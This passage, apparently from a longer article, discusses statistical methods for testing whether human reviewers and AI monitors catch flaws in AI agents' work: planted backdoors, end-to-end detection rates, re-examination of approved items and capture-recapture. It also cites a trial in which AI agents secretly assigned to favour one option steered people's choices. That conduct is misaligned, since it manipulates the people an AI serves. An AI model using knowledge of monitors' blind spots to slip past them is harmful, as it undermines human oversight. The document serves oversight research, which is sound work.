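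But repeating a review usually gave the same result. In 21 of the 32 combinations of file and version, all three runs found the defect or all three missed it. When Kwon treated each file as one trial, the 1.7% became 6.25%, and no difference between versions remained statistically significant. Kwon estimates that the experiment needed 12 to 25 files, and that more runs on the same eight would not have been a substitute.

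The same thing happens if a company plants many copies of a few flaws. A standard approximation for the number of independent trials that n planted errors are worth is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of copies of each flaw and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes for two copies. Suppose the company plants 30 copies of each of ten flaws, and its reviewers catch all 300.

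| Correlation between copies | Effective number of errors | Detection rate demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 96.2% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 85.7% |
| 1 | 10 | 74.1% |

If reviewers either know a flaw or don't, the company has run only ten independent tests, not 300. Using too few reviewers also weakens the test. If the same ten people caught all 300 errors, the company would know a lot about those ten, but up to a quarter of its other reviewers could still be people who would miss them.

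The correlation is hard to know in advance and can't be estimated from a test with no misses, so the safest course is to plant many different flaws and spread them over many reviewers.

### Testing monitors and people together

At AI companies, human reviewers mostly read what automated monitors flag, so a test that plants flaws only among flagged records doesn't measure what the monitors miss. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research propose an end-to-end test. A company would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout its agents' activity and report the share that neither the monitors nor the reviewers catch.

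A safety case should count a planted flaw as missed if nobody acts on it, even if a monitor flagged it. Suppose a company plants 300 flaws and its monitors flag 270. People confirm 180 of those and dismiss or never read the other 90. They also find three of the 30 that the monitors missed. If a monitor's flag were enough to count as detection, only 27 flaws, or 9%, would count as missed. But nobody acted on the 90, so the safety case should use the 117 flaws, or 39%, that would have gone ahead.

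A reviewer may also identify a flaw without anyone correcting it. Pistillo and colleagues partly address this with a separate measure of the time from the agent's action until people have reviewed and fixed the flagged problem. A company could test identification and correction together by recording whether someone stopped each planted flaw before it would have done harm.

As of November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues knew of no published test of this kind on the human reviewers. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Automated reviewers have had more attention. Apollo has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's by planting failures of varying severity in real agent records, so much of the material for testing people may already exist.

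OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four automated layers followed by a human response. OpenAI evaluates its monitoring with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming, in which testers try to get past the safeguards. OpenAI could use any of these methods to measure the human responders' detection rate too, if it scored their decisions separately from the monitors' flags.

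The number of records people read limits how fast such a test can run. Anthropic's staff read about 50 a week, so reading 299 planted flaws would take them six weeks, even if they read nothing else and every flaw reached them. With five planted flaws a week, the test would take 60 weeks, and by then the company would have replaced the model whose errors the flaws imitated.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest a similar test for decisions that a company reserves for people, such as whether to deploy a model. Agents would submit deliberately flawed proposals, and the company would count how many the decision-makers overrule. In a trial they cite, each person's AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. This suggests that such approvals need testing, although 86% isn't a miss rate, since the favoured option may have been a reasonable choice.

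### Airports and laboratories

Regulators in other fields already require tests like this. Pistillo and colleagues point to the US Transportation Security Administration, which projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds and measures how often the screeners spot the images. American clinical laboratories must process samples whose known results are withheld from them, alongside patients' samples. Laboratories that don't comply face sanctions.

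An organization can run the tests without learning from them. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, recommended that the Transportation Security Administration make sure its testing data were complete and use them fully to improve training and operations.

Regular small tests are also better at exposing bad performance than at proving good performance. If a laboratory gets five samples three times a year and reports all 15 correctly, it has shown with 95% confidence only that its accuracy is at least about 82%. But a laboratory that got six of the 15 wrong would clearly have a problem.

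In the mammography experiment by Evans and colleagues, radiologists caught 35 of the 50 cancers inserted into their real work. If the 50 cases are treated as independent, this result demonstrates a detection rate of at least about 57%, or a reduction factor of 2.4, compared with 3.3 for the observed rate of 70%. Inserting 299 cancers at the same pace would have taken about four and a half years.

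### Re-examining approved items

A company can also look for real errors by drawing a random sample of the items its reviewers approved and having someone examine each one much more thoroughly than the original reviewer could. Lawyers who search large collections of documents use a similar check called an elusion test.

The reviewers' own flags can't demonstrate a detection rate. Kwon notes that a review process can make its findings look more accurate by dropping the doubtful ones, and the reported accuracy doesn't show how many of those were real problems. Kwon's process therefore re-examines the dropped findings before it counts a review as complete.

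*Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) proves a more general version of the point. In its setting, AI agents screen a collection and pass some items to a human assessor, who judges only those. The assessor's judgements show how many of the agents' selections were right but put no useful limit on how many good items the agents missed. Without assumptions about the agents, setting such a limit requires judging some of the items they didn't pass on.

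Suppose the software company's reviewers catch 900 harmful changes in a year and approve about 99,000 changes. Experts re-examine a random 5,000 of the approved changes and find five harmful ones. At that rate, the reviewers missed an estimated 99 harmful changes, so they detected about 90%. But because the sample contained only five harmful changes, the number missed could plausibly be from about 30 to 230, and the detection rate from 80% to 97%.

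To show with 95% confidence that no more than ten harmful changes escaped, the experts would have to re-examine about 23,600 of the 99,000 approved changes, even if they found no harmful ones. At 15 minutes each, that would take 5,900 hours, nearly 80 times as long as reviewing 299 planted errors. The experts would spend most of that time on sound code, because harmful changes are so rare among approved ones.

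Those figures also assume that the experts never miss anything. If they caught only half of the errors in their sample, they would need to read 47,200 changes. If they tended to miss the same errors as the original reviewers, even that many wouldn't be enough, and the company would see a clean result despite the missed errors. Re-examination is therefore most informative when the experts have something the reviewers lacked, such as a day to build tests or the agent's full record of its work.

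Its advantage is that the errors are real, so nobody has to argue that they resemble what the AI produces. The reviewers' working conditions also stay the same.

### Overlap between reviewers

A company can estimate how many errors two reviewers both missed by having them review the same items separately. Ecologists use the same method, capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked.

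Suppose Ana and Ben review the same changes. Both find 20 of the errors, only Ana finds another 20, and only Ben finds another 10. Ana found 20 of Ben's 30 errors, so if Ben's errors are a fair sample, she finds two-thirds of all errors. As she found 40, there should be 60 in total, and 10 that neither found. The general formula is

missed by both = (found only by Ana × found only by Ben) / found by both

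This works only if Ben is no more likely to find an error that Ana found than one she missed. Usually he is more likely to, because some errors are easier for everyone. Suppose there are 1,000 errors of mixed difficulty, as in the last section, and each reviewer detects 75% of the easier half and 8% of the harder half. On average, both find about 284 errors and each finds about 131 that the other misses, so the formula gives an estimate of 60 errors missed by both, when the actual number is about 454.

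Chang and Zhang therefore use the formula as a lower limit on the number of errors that remain. The limit holds if reviewers' finds are positively dependent, meaning that an error found by one reviewer is at least as likely as the average error to be found by the other. The paper's worked example is an invented conference with 1,000 submissions, where three AI reviewers nominate papers and human experts judge only the nominated ones. A paper worth accepting in this example corresponds to a harmful item in review.

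The AI reviewers nominate 200 papers and the experts accept 120. Of those 120, each AI reviewer alone nominated 30, each pair without the third nominated 6, and all three nominated 12. To estimate how many acceptable papers the AI reviewers missed, Chang and Zhang set aside everything that the third reviewer nominated. Among the rest, the first reviewer alone found 30, the second alone found 30 and both found 6, so all three missed at least 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 acceptable papers. The AI reviewers therefore found at most 120 of 270, or 44%. They may have found as little as 13%, because all 800 papers that none of them nominated could have been acceptable.

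The conference can obtain 200 more expert judgements. If a fourth AI reviewer resembled the other three, it would add at most 30 acceptable papers. Experts judging a random 192 of the 800 rejected papers would find at least 36 acceptable ones on average, and could estimate the number among all 800 to within 50 with 95% confidence. The random sample is clearly the better use of the judgements for a conference that wants to know what it is missing. A margin of 50 in 1,000 would be far too wide for the software company, where only ten changes in 1,000 are harmful.

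The assumption fails when reviewers specialise. If Ana checks only security and Ben only arithmetic, they will rarely find the same error, so the formula will give a huge estimate of missed errors even if both are excellent. Chang and Zhang recommend applying the formula to one speciality at a time.

If reviewers check the same work and find mostly different errors, the company has good reason to doubt a claimed detection rate of 99%. Even a lot of overlap between the errors they find wouldn't show that the rate is high enough, because the reviewers may all notice the same things, and errors that no reviewer could notice don't appear in the counts.

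### Are planted errors a fair test?

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. Kwon tested an AI scorer on 206 false claims designed at three levels of difficulty, and it rejected all of them. The claims meant to be hard were no harder than the others, because many contained invented names that were easy to spot without close reading. Kwon then made 12 subtler false claims by changing a location or number in true claims about the code, or by reversing their meaning. Kwon predicted that the scorer would reject 40% to 75% of these, but it rejected all of them. Half were claims that the code was correct, which the scorer could reject based on their form alone.

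People who build test errors therefore can't rely on their own sense of how hard the errors are to catch. A company can reduce the problem by planting mistakes that its AI really made, especially ones that reviewers once approved. It can then compare the detection rate with an estimate from re-examining approved items. If reviewers catch 95% of planted errors but the re-examination suggests they catch 80% of real ones, the planted errors were too easy and the safety case should use 80%. Some bias remains, because a company can't plant a kind of error that nobody has noticed.

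Reviewers may also take more care if they suspect a test. Pistillo and colleagues accept that such tests plausibly overstate how much people detect in ordinary work. The company can partly address this by making planted items look exactly like real ones, with the same authors, format and timing. Afterwards, it can ask reviewers to guess which items it planted. If they guess no better than chance, they can't have saved their effort for the planted ones. They could still be working harder on every item, so a two-week test could overstate their usual detection rate. A permanent test avoids this problem because the extra effort would become part of their ordinary work.

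Finally, planting errors makes errors more common, and people tend to catch a larger share of common errors than of rare ones. This hardly matters for the software company's harmful changes as a whole, because 299 planted errors a year would raise their share of all changes only from 1% to 1.3%, but it matters a lot for severe errors, because planting 299 of those would raise the yearly total from 10 to 309. If rarity raised code reviewers' miss rate as much as it did for radiologists in the mammography experiment, a 1% miss rate during the test would rise to about 2.5% once the planting stopped.

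The company could plant fewer errors at a time and accept a slower test, or plant errors at two different rates to see whether detection changes. It could also keep planting errors permanently, so that reviewers always work under the conditions in which the company measured them. The extra practice might also improve their detection, as scattered test items did in the letter-search experiment by Becker and colleagues. But the measured rate would hold only while the planting continued, so the safety case would have to list the planting as a safeguard and state how much of the reviewers' time it takes.
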